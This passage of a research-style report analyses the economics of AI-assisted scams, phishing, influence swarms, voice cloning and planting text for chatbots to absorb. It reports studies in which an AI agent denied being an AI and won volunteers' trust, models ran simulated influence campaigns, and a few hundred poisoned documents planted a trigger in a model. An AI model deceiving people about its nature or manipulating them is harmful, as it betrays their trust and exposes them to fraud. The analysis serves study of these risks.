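Equipment costs little by comparison. One survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost just over $200. Workers try not to waste time on people who won't pay, so they ask early about a person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who has little money, seldom replies or stays suspicious.

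### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

An obviously dubious opening message can do some of this sorting without extra work from the scammer. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why so many emails offering a share of a stolen fortune mention Nigeria, even though the country's name was already widely associated with this fraud. In one online collection, 51% of these emails mentioned it.

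Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that making a scam email absurd helps the scammer. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. A believable email would attract many people who realise it is a scam only after the scammer has spent hours on them. An absurd one puts most of those people off at the start.

Suppose a conversation costs the scammer C, each victim pays G, and d is the share of conversations that end in payment. The average profit per conversation is d × G − C, so talking to a group of people pays only if:

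**d > C ÷ G**

(Herley writes the right-hand side as C ÷ (G + C), because he defines G as the gain after subtracting the cost of the conversation. The result is the same.)

If each victim pays $2,000 and each conversation costs $20, a scammer needs at least 1% of the people contacted to pay in order to break even. If each conversation costs 50 cents, the scammer needs only 0.025%, or one person in 4,000.

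This also changes which opening message works best. In the hypothetical example below, a believable email attracts three times as many victims as an absurd one, but twenty times as many replies.

| | Absurd email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Victims who pay $2,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | $20,000 | A loss of $280,000 |
| Profit at 50 cents per conversation | $39,500 | $110,000 |

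When conversation takes little effort, scammers no longer need an implausible opening to put sensible people off. Their openings may therefore become more believable, and people would lose a warning sign they have learned to recognise.

### Who becomes worth approaching

When conversation is cheap, cautious people become worth approaching because a scammer can afford thousands of failures for each success. People with less money also become worth approaching. If 1% of a group will pay, a scammer has to take more than $2,000 from each victim to make a profit when conversations cost $20 each, but just over $50 when they cost 50 cents. People who speak a language that few scammers know also become easier to reach.

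Herley's model can give a rough idea of the scale. The next table uses it in a new calculation for a population of a million people, of whom 1,000 would each lose $2,000 if a scammer approached them. The calculation assumes that, given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer picks the right one 90% of the time.

| Cost per conversation | Victims | Other people approached |
|---|---|---|
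| $20 | About 360 | About 15,000 |
| $0.50 | About 950 | About 440,000 |

The number of victims less than triples, but the scammer approaches about 30 times as many people who don't become victims. People approached this often would probably become warier, so the second row may overstate the number of victims.

Cheap conversation also makes it easier to start a scam with little money. If one conversation in a thousand succeeds on average, a scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first thousand. Those thousand conversations would cost $20,000 at $20 each, but $500 at 50 cents each.

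Cheaper conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley discusses, which is to waste scammers' time with people who pretend to be interested. Suppose 2% of real replies lead to a payment of $2,000. If each conversation costs $20, one fake reply for every real one wipes out the profit, but if each costs 50 cents, it takes 79 fake replies for every real one.

The scammer still has to find people to talk to, and AI doesn't make that free. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation when they advertised on Meta. At that price, at least 0.18% of the people would have to pay the scammer for the scam to break even, about seven times the share needed at 50 cents per conversation.

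AI makes the least difference when a single victim is very valuable to the attacker. A spy who wants one politician's emails, or a thief who wants access to one bank, could already justify weeks of a skilled person's time.

### A week of conversation with a person and an AI

The calculation assumes that an AI is as good at winning trust as a person. Gressel and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each a day, over seven days. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

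Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% (ten people) installed the app at the AI's request and 18% (four people) at the human partner's. They also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". When volunteers suspected it was an AI, it denied this, and nearly all believed it.

This is good evidence that an AI can pass as a new friend for a week, but how large its lead is remains very uncertain. The difference is only six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool. The human partners had only six hours of training, so they may have been less skilled than real scammers. The volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, so the study can't show whether an AI would hold the interest of a stranger who could stop replying. Installing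 a free app also doesn't show that someone would hand over their savings.

Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it suggests that the conversations contained clues the volunteers had explained away at the time.

AI companies' safeguards did little to prevent such deception. Under the agent's instructions, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic never disclosed that they were AI in 300 attempts. The researchers also ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three content filters, none of which correctly identified any of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain open threats and demands for money. Romance-baiting looks like ordinary friendship until the last stage, so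 little in it would trigger a model's refusal.

### Phishing by hand and by machine

Phishing takes less conversation but can take just as much research. In spear phishing, the attacker studies a person and writes an email meant to persuade them to click on a harmful link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared emails produced by people and by AI, sending them to 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. The volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing.

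The AI's emails did as well as the experts', with 54% of recipients clicking in each group. But with only about 25 people per group, either figure could easily be off by 20 points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI researched each recipient and wrote to them individually, so the comparison wasn't quite equal. When the researchers did the same individual work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for about four cents.

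A larger test gave a different result. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. This time a senior researcher wrote individually to 100 people, after researching each for five minutes.

| Study | Email | Recipients | Clicked | Cost per email |
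|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary scam email | About 25 | 12% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues | One expert email for the whole group | About 25 | 54% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written for each person by AI | About 25 | 54% | 4 cents |
| Heiding and colleagues | The same with human review | About 25 | 56% | 4 cents and a few minutes' work |
| Czybik and colleagues | The same email for everyone | About 3,650 | 4% | – |
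| Czybik and colleagues | Written for each person by AI | About 3,180 | 10% | 3 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues | Written for each person by an expert | 99 | 24% | 7 minutes' work |

The expert did more than twice as well as the AI. That may be partly because Czybik and colleagues ran only small open-weight models on their own computers, and these models handled long profiles badly. The more information a profile contained, the vaguer the email became, and people with the most public information clicked only about half as often as the rest. A leading model would probably have done better. The employees also knew that a phishing test was coming, which may explain why click rates were lower than in the earlier study.

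AI was still much cheaper per click. At 3 cents an email and a 10% click rate, each click cost 30 cents. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues used for attackers in poorer countries, seven minutes of work costs 64 cents, so the expert's clicks would cost $2.64 each. AI is the better choice for an attacker who can reach thousands of people, but one with only a hundred possible targets, each worth a lot, would do better to write by hand.

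Neither study measured how much money a click brings in. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. With a 54% click rate, an email would earn about $1.72 on average. That is less than the $3.10 that 34 minutes of work costs at Russian wages, but far more than the 14 cents for an automated email and a minute of supervision. On these assumptions, individually researched phishing would be profitable with AI but not by hand. The attacker would need about 10,000 targets to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system, or 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to a payment.

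### What scammers have done with AI

Scam compounds adopted AI quickly. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI use, and all of them reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several victims at once, but none described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

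OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked and sent them to Telegram, where staff took over with help from ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed each man to make increasingly large payments. One demand was for 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200 (OpenAI gives $12,000, apparently by mistake).

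The operators' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thought they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. If they made $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each victim lost about $300, far less than in a typical romance-baiting scam. These are guesses based on vague figures, but the C ÷ G rule would predict small losses when a chatbot does the early work.

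A second Cambodian network in the same report targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and American officials who could recover the money for a fee, and it used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The FBI has warned the public about this scam. Earlier victims are unusually likely to pay, so targeting them was worthwhile even when people had to do all the work without AI.

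Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 also includes a network of fake dating apps. The report describes an apparently Russian espionage group that used AI to research targets, set up phishing sites, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. AI did much of the group's routine phishing work, and the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole mail from at least eight.

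### What people still do

Every insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior staff handle the final stage of a romance-baiting scam. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so managers give it to the people they trust most. Staff also run the fake investment sites and launder the money. Victims sometimes ask for a video call, and a worker then appears briefly, usually using a computer-generated face.

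These jobs limit how far a scam can grow. If AI triples the number of people who are ready to invest, the syndicate needs about three times as many closers, unless they work faster. It also has to launder three times as much money. Herley made a similar point about stolen bank passwords. Criminals may hold millions of them but can't turn them into cash without recruiting people to move the money.

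### Does AI replace forced labour or add to it?

So far, AI has mostly supplemented human labor in scams. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. One worker in a compound may handle dozens of conversations at once. If a worker costs $2 an hour in food, housing and guards and keeps 20 conversations going, each conversation costs 10 cents an hour. Inference for a 14-minute political conversation costs about five cents, or about 21 cents an hour.

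The interviews ended in 2025, and this advantage may already be gone. An 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made to a small model in July 2026, would lower the model's cost to about 4 cents an hour.

Even then, a syndicate may not release its workers. It pays them little or nothing, so releasing them saves little, and with AI each worker can deceive more people. Lower costs also make more people worth approaching. In the short run, syndicates will most likely keep their workers and find more victims.

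Police raids could change this, because a syndicate that automated the first two stages could shrink the Myanmar division from about 300 people to about 40, who would be much easier to hide or move. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable and expect pressure on the compounds to push syndicates towards it. Their forecast depends on AI being able to keep up a false friendship for months, which their one-week test could not show. New gangs may automate sooner, since they start without a compound and would need only a few people to close the deals and move the money.

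## Can AI do any manipulation that people could not do at any price?

Very few kinds of AI manipulation would be impossible for people at any price, and nobody has yet shown that those few change many minds. An operator with unlimited money can always hire more people, so a technique is strictly new only if more people would not be enough to match it. Four techniques come closest to meeting that standard: swarms of AI personas that learn together, live imitation of a known person, influence through a popular AI assistant, and persuasion stronger than any human's.

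### Personas that learn together

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content, and they adapt to people's responses in real time. They can work across platforms and need little human supervision.

Such a swarm would map who talks to whom in an online community and which topics matter there, and its personas would join the community's conversations using local slang. When one version of a message did well, the swarm would pass it to the other personas, and each would reword it. This could create a false impression of agreement, which would be persuasive because people tend to trust a view more when several others seem to have reached it independently.

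The nearest human equivalent is a troll farm. At the Internet Research Agency's quotas and costs, running 10,000 personas would take about 1,000 workers and $17 million a year, which many governments could afford. Governments have also used people for long-term infiltration. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and even more informants, some of whom spent years inside the opposition groups they reported on.

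But hiring more staff can't make people share what they learn as fast as agents do. Suppose each of the 1,000 workers has 20 exchanges a day and writes a one-line summary of each. At five seconds a line, a worker would need almost 28 hours to read one day's summaries, and each new hire would add 20 more lines. Managers could pass on only the main lessons, but that takes time and loses detail. An agent can search the whole record before every reply, so coordination this fast and detailed is newly possible in the strict sense.

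Testing more messages may not give AI swarms much more influence, because the tests need real people to respond. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could run millions of small experiments, each comparing versions of a message. If 1% of people respond to one version and 1.1% to another, it takes about 160,000 views of each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. A million such experiments would need over 300 billion views. Even if the better version doubled the response to 2%, the million experiments would need nearly 5 billion views. A swarm would therefore be limited by how much attention people have to give, as a human campaign is.

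Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, the models worked on an imitation social media platform with moderators and opponents, and one scenario was voter suppression. With their safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models at the time refused nearly every task. Without them, only two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result probably understates what is possible now, but a simulated platform can't show how real people would react.

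In the real world, the agent-run campaigns of 2026 were crude, and it is unclear whether their agents shared memories or learned from each other's results. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, distinguishes swarms from botnets and from human-led campaigns that use AI. It concludes that the components of a swarm are emerging, but that nobody has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues likewise describe most harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in courts and election officials, as possibilities.

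### Imitating a known person

People have long impersonated public figures in live conversations. In 1995 a Montreal radio host, Pierre Brassard, phoned Queen Elizabeth II while posing as Canada's prime minister and kept her talking for about 17 minutes. Two decades later, a gang posed as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. In some video calls, a gang member wore a silicone mask of the minister's face. The gang took more than €50 million, so the mask and the actor's time must have cost a tiny fraction of the proceeds.

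The best-known fraud with AI-made faces brought in less. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting in which the apparent chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage, so even this case was probably not a live imitation.

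AI mainly makes imitating a famous person cheaper and puts it within reach of more groups. A producer can already hire someone who does a good impression of a president, but hardly anyone could learn to sound like a particular accountant's boss well enough to fool the accountant. There may be no one who can imitate some private people's voices at any price, while software can copy almost anyone's from a recording. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. The study used recordings of strangers, and fooling listeners with those is easier than fooling a relative in conversation.

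Live imitation of any chosen private person is therefore probably new in the strict sense. It may add less to fraud than its novelty suggests, because scammers could already phone older people, claim to be a grandchild in trouble and blame the unfamiliar voice on tears or a bad line. A cloned voice mostly helps scammers deceive people who would have noticed that the voice was wrong.

### Owning the assistant

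The owner of an AI assistant can choose what it tells its users, much as a newspaper's owner can choose what the paper prints. *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (Ladd and Lenz, 2009) estimates that British papers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour. People can buy this kind of influence, though it is expensive. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for The Washington Post in 2013.

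Search engines also gave their owners this power before chatbots existed, and in a form that is harder to notice. In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), Epstein and Robertson had undecided voters look up candidates on a search engine whose rankings favoured one candidate. The rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. The participants used the search engine once, in an experiment, so the effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, where voters have many other sources.

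Biased assistants have similar effects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and this changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. Neither experiment shows how long these changes last.

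Using people to do the work of a biased AI assistant would take an enormous staff. If each of the main chatbots' 121 million daily users had a 14-minute conversation with a person instead, the service would need about 3.5 million staff on eight-hour shifts and cost roughly $150 million a day, even at troll-farm wages. That would be absurd but possible, so scale alone doesn't make this kind of manipulation strictly new. Secrecy is a better argument that it is new, because no employer could get 3.5 million people to promote the same hidden slant without someone revealing it. The owner of an AI assistant can add the slant with one instruction that only a few employees see.

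Even then, the manipulation might not stay secret, because anyone can question the assistant. In May 2025 xAI's assistant, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the same day, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A subtler slant that appeared only in answers about one policy would be much harder to spot.

### Planting text for models to absorb

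Someone who doesn't own an AI assistant can try to influence it by publishing text for it to find. People call this "LLM grooming", after large language models. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. The sites have few human readers, which is one reason researchers suspect they are meant for software to read.

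Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers if the chatbot finds it while searching the web or if a developer includes it in the data used to train the model. A developer can quickly block a website from searches but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

Audits differ on how often this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of grooming in a small audit, where only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They argued that chatbots cite such sites mostly when reliable sources have published little on a question. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, since NewsGuard asked specifically about falsehoods the network had spread. Its figure is a better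 guide to how chatbots answer questions about those stories than to what ordinary users see.

Evidence about training data is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share, since the archive adds roughly 2 billion items a month, but it could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

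The researchers could not test whether models had learned the Pravda pages, because the training data for the large open model they used, Llama 3.1, ended in December 2023. They tested older propaganda instead. When they gave the model the first sentence of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it could not reproduce text from a site run by the Doppelgänger campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. It also could not reproduce text from a group of pro-China sites, because their design meant that the archive had saved the pages without the articles.

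Even if a model can recite an article, it may not repeat the article's claims when someone asks about Ukraine. DFRLab cites an experiment in which as few as 250 planted documents compromised a model. That experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing what they say about a war.

The nearest human equivalent to planting text for chatbots is search-engine optimisation, the work of getting a website to appear high in search results. The Internet Research Agency had a department for it. Planting text for chatbots is mostly a cheaper version of the same work with a new target. Its success depends on developers' filters and on how much reliable writing already exists.

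### Persuasion stronger than any human's

Even if an AI beat every human persuader in a contest, people with more help might still match it. To show that AI can do something people could not do at any price, researchers would have to compare it with the best persuaders working in teams, with prepared text and colleagues to look up facts. They would also need to test beliefs or actions that matter to the participants, and check months later whether the effects lasted.

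The AI that competed against elite debaters met the lower standard, at least in typed conversations with paid strangers. But its lead depended on writing more and faster than the debaters could. A well-prepared team might match it, though nobody has tried. Most of the lead had faded when the researchers checked months later.

People also persuade others to do much more than such experiments test. Romance-baiting scammers persuade people to hand over their life savings, and for ethical reasons no experiment has had an AI attempt anything comparable. An AI could therefore be better than any person at debate but not at fraud.

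Developers' own tests can't settle the question either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 610 people in Britain either talked to a chatbot trying to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. The test measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but didn't do significantly better. Because the test compared AI with flashcards rather than with people, it can't show that either model is superhuman.

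Researchers would have to look for superhuman persuasion subject by subject, because results on one subject may not carry over to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The AI's success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict its success on another, and it was least successful on health.

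xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans". xAI tested for this with a word game in which Grok tried to trick another AI model into saying a codeword. Grok won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that Grok's persuasive abilities did not pose a significant risk. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that plays this game badly might still be very good at persuading a person.

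### How developers classify manipulation

AI companies publish safety policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for. Whether manipulation belongs on the list depends partly on whether a company thinks AI makes new kinds of manipulation possible or only makes existing kinds cheaper.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion when it revised the framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. If AI only makes existing propaganda cheaper, persuasion fails the novelty condition even if the amount of propaganda rises a hundredfold. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, including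 limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures suit a problem of cost because they make misuse harder without requiring a less persuasive model.

Outside experts disagreed about the change. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher called it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Both reasons could be true, since a risk can grow while remaining hard to measure.

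By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its policy in September of that year. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company recommends only moderate security for such models, arguing that the harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself.

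Under this threshold, manipulation is mainly a question of capability. For cyberattacks, the company's Gemini report estimates how far AI could reduce the cost of an attack, but its manipulation test measures how much a conversation changes people. A model that made influence campaigns far cheaper without being more persuasive could therefore get the same score as its predecessor.

European rules have since narrowed the gap between the companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation, as CSET explains. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a convenient way to comply with the AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

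OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian requirements, lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks. It sets levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release rather than test for beforehand. OpenAI has therefore listed manipulation as a risk again without abandoning the view behind its 2025 decision.

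Similarly, Anthropic did not name manipulation as a risk when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but included it in a later description. The company's separate policy on catastrophic risks still sets no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's test of autonomous campaigns measures how much of an operator's work a model can do, while Google DeepMind's test measures persuasion. A model could therefore do well on Anthropic's test without being any more persuasive than a troll-farm worker.

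## What changes when one more attempt at persuasion costs almost nothing?

If AI mostly makes existing kinds of manipulation cheaper, its effect depends on who decides to run a campaign at the new price. A campaign is worth running if the expected gain is greater than the total cost:

**expected gain > F + n × m**

F is the fixed cost, n is the number of attempts at persuasion and m is the marginal cost of each attempt. In the hypothetical example below, every operator pays $20,000 to set up, and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $1 to 1 cent.

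| Operator | Expected gain | Attempts | Total cost at $1 each | Total cost at 1 cent each | Worth running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State influencing a foreign election | $15 million | 10 million | $10,020,000 | $120,000 | At either price |
| Firm opposing a regulation | $150,000 | 200,000 | $220,000 | $22,000 | Only at 1 cent |
| Local candidate | $10,000 | 5,000 | $25,000 | $20,050 | At neither price |

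Only the firm runs a campaign it would not have run at the old cost. The state saves 99% of its costs but would have run its campaign anyway. The candidate would save only 20% and still stays out, because setting up the campaign costs twice what it could gain.

The candidate can take part only if the fixed cost falls too. A company that runs influence campaigns for clients could pay the $20,000 set-up cost once and spread it over 50 candidates. Each would then pay $400 for the set-up and $50 for the messages, plus the company's profit. So whether small operators take up manipulation may depend more on such companies than on the price of a model.

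Legal risk also acts as a fixed cost that AI does not reduce, though it is lower for some operators than for others. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* points out that the US Federal Election Commission has authority over candidates and their agents, but not over foreign governments or private firms that run AI personas from abroad. Prosecutors can use other laws against foreigners, but only case by case.

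A hundredfold fall in price is an extreme case. It could apply to an operator who already has an audience, but not to one who pays $2 to $4 to start each conversation.

### Smaller targets, more languages and more tries

Dividing the entry rule by n shows that each attempt has to bring in more than m + F ÷ n. F ÷ n is a fifth of a cent in the state's campaign and $4 in the candidate's. Small targets such as a council vote therefore become attractive mainly to operators who have already paid the fixed cost. A group already set up for a national election can add a council vote for little more than the price of the messages.

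Each new language used to add a fixed cost. If a translator costs $3,000 and every thousand speakers are worth $50 to the operator, a language needs 60,000 speakers to be worth including. A model that does the same work for $30 would lower that minimum to 600.

A campaign can target a single person. According to The Regulatory Review, a leaked GoLaxy document identified 117 members of the US Congress as targets. A state could always afford to assign staff to people that important, so cheap attempts make more difference for officials whom nobody would have paid an employee to study, such as a town's planning officer.

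Operators can also try more often. Suppose changing one person's mind is worth $150, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each later attempt has half the chance of the one before. The first attempt is then worth $1.50 and the second 75 cents. If each attempt costs $1, the operator stops after one. If each costs 1 cent, the operator makes eight. The person receives eight times as many messages, but the chance of changing their mind only doubles, to about 2%.

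### Messages compete for attention

That calculation considers only one operator, but many may want the same people's attention. Suppose the residents of a town read a total of 200,000 posts a day, and each reading is worth a tenth of a cent to whoever wrote the post. Together the readings are worth $200 a day. Operators will keep adding posts until they are spending $200 a day in total, because beyond that the average post loses money.

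If a post costs 1 cent, the operators can publish 20,000 posts for $200, and each is read ten times on average. If a post costs a hundredth of a cent, they can publish 2 million for the same $200, but most are never read. The residents still read 200,000 posts in total, so publishing a hundred times as many changes no more minds.

This assumes that manipulators compete only with each other, but they also compete with honest writers. In the 2016 feeds that Eady and colleagues studied, about 3% of the posts from Russian accounts, national news media and politicians came from the Russian accounts. If those accounts had posted a hundred times as much and people had read a random selection of posts from all three groups, the Russian share would have risen to 74%.

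Platforms rank the posts they show, so an account with no followers can post hundreds of times a day without appearing in anyone's feed. How far cheap messages crowd out honest ones therefore depends heavily on that ranking.

### When rivals have the same tools

An operator's opponents can use AI as well. Suppose two sides compete over a decision that is worth $100,000 to each of them, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the messages. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If the first side sends x messages at a cost of a each, and the second sends y at a cost of b each, the first side's expected profit is:

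**$100,000 × x ÷ (x + y) − a × x**

Each side adds messages until the next one costs as much as it is expected to bring in. For the first side, that happens when $100,000 × y ÷ (x + y)² = a, and for the second, when $100,000 × x ÷ (x + y)² = b. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y ÷ x = a ÷ b, so the first side wins with probability b ÷ (a + b).

If both sides pay $1 a message, each sends 25,000 messages, spends $25,000 and wins half the time. If the price falls to 1 cent for both, each sends 2.5 million messages but spends the same amount and wins just as often, because the extra messages offset each other. The public receives a hundred times as many messages.

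The effect of cheaper persuasion does not cancel out if one side's costs fall further than the other's. A side that has a person check every AI draft pays about 13 cents a post, while a side that publishes everything unread pays about 1 cent. At those prices, the side that skips checking wins 93% of the time. The checked posts would have to be 13 times as persuasive to make the odds even.

Money matters more when the two sides have fixed budgets. A side with $90,000 beats a side with $10,000 nine times out of ten, whether a message costs $1 or 1 cent. If each side must first spend $8,000 on setup, the poorer side has only $2,000 left for messages, and its chance of winning falls from 10% to about 2%.

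Cheaper messages do help the poorer side if extra messages eventually stop having any effect. Suppose this happens after a million messages and there is no set-up cost. At 1 cent a message, both sides can afford a million, so the odds become even.

The contest treats true and false messages alike. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two kinds of message have the same effect. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.

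The debunking side therefore lost very little by being honest, while lying allowed the other side to match it. An unscrupulous operator gains from being willing to lie, but on this evidence not enough to beat an honest opponent who talks to the same people. After a second conversation in which the AI corrected its earlier false claims, the misled participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, though, few people get a correction within minutes of being misled.

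### What happened with email spam

Email made messages almost free decades before language models did. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam led to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed some of the spam it was already sending so that the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. The purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

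Spammers could rent delivery for a little under $80 per million emails, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. At that price, sending these emails would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what they could have earned. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were sending the spam themselves, since only someone who already controlled the computers could make a profit.

Spam also cost more per customer than advertising by post, even though it was thousands of times cheaper per message, because so few messages led to a sale. At the rental price, delivering enough spam to make one sale would have cost about $1,000, while posted advertising cost as little as $12 per response. The true gap is smaller, since not every response is a sale. The researchers warned against applying the success rate they measured to other kinds of spam, and 28 purchases is a very small sample.

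Spam did a lot of harm even though it earned little. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and nearly all of the harm fell on people who bought nothing. Cheap political manipulation could similarly waste a great deal of people's time, or make them distrust genuine messages, even if it hardly ever changes a vote.

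Filtering is one reason so few emails led to a sale. Of the hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point. Those that joined the list after they began sending spam typically did so within an hour and a half. Spammers had responded to earlier filters by hijacking more computers, sending more email and using software to make every message different. Filters left spam profitable mainly for people who could send it extremely cheaply. Rao and Reiley add that the harm would have been much greater if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

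Political manipulation may be harder to filter than pharmacy spam. Pharmacy spam needs a link and a way to pay, which filters and investigators can trace, while a political comment needs neither. A platform that hides a genuine political opinion by mistake also silences someone, whereas hiding a genuine email is usually only a nuisance. And people rarely forward pharmacy adverts to their friends, but many will share a false story about a politician they dislike, so the message then comes from a real person's account.

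### What rulers might do with cheap persuasion

Spammers want a sale, and most influence operations try to push opinion in one direction. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) instead considers a ruling elite whose aims may change. In each period, chance determines which of two policies the elite prefers, and the elite needs the support of half the public to enact it. The elite can pay to shift public support by any amount, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

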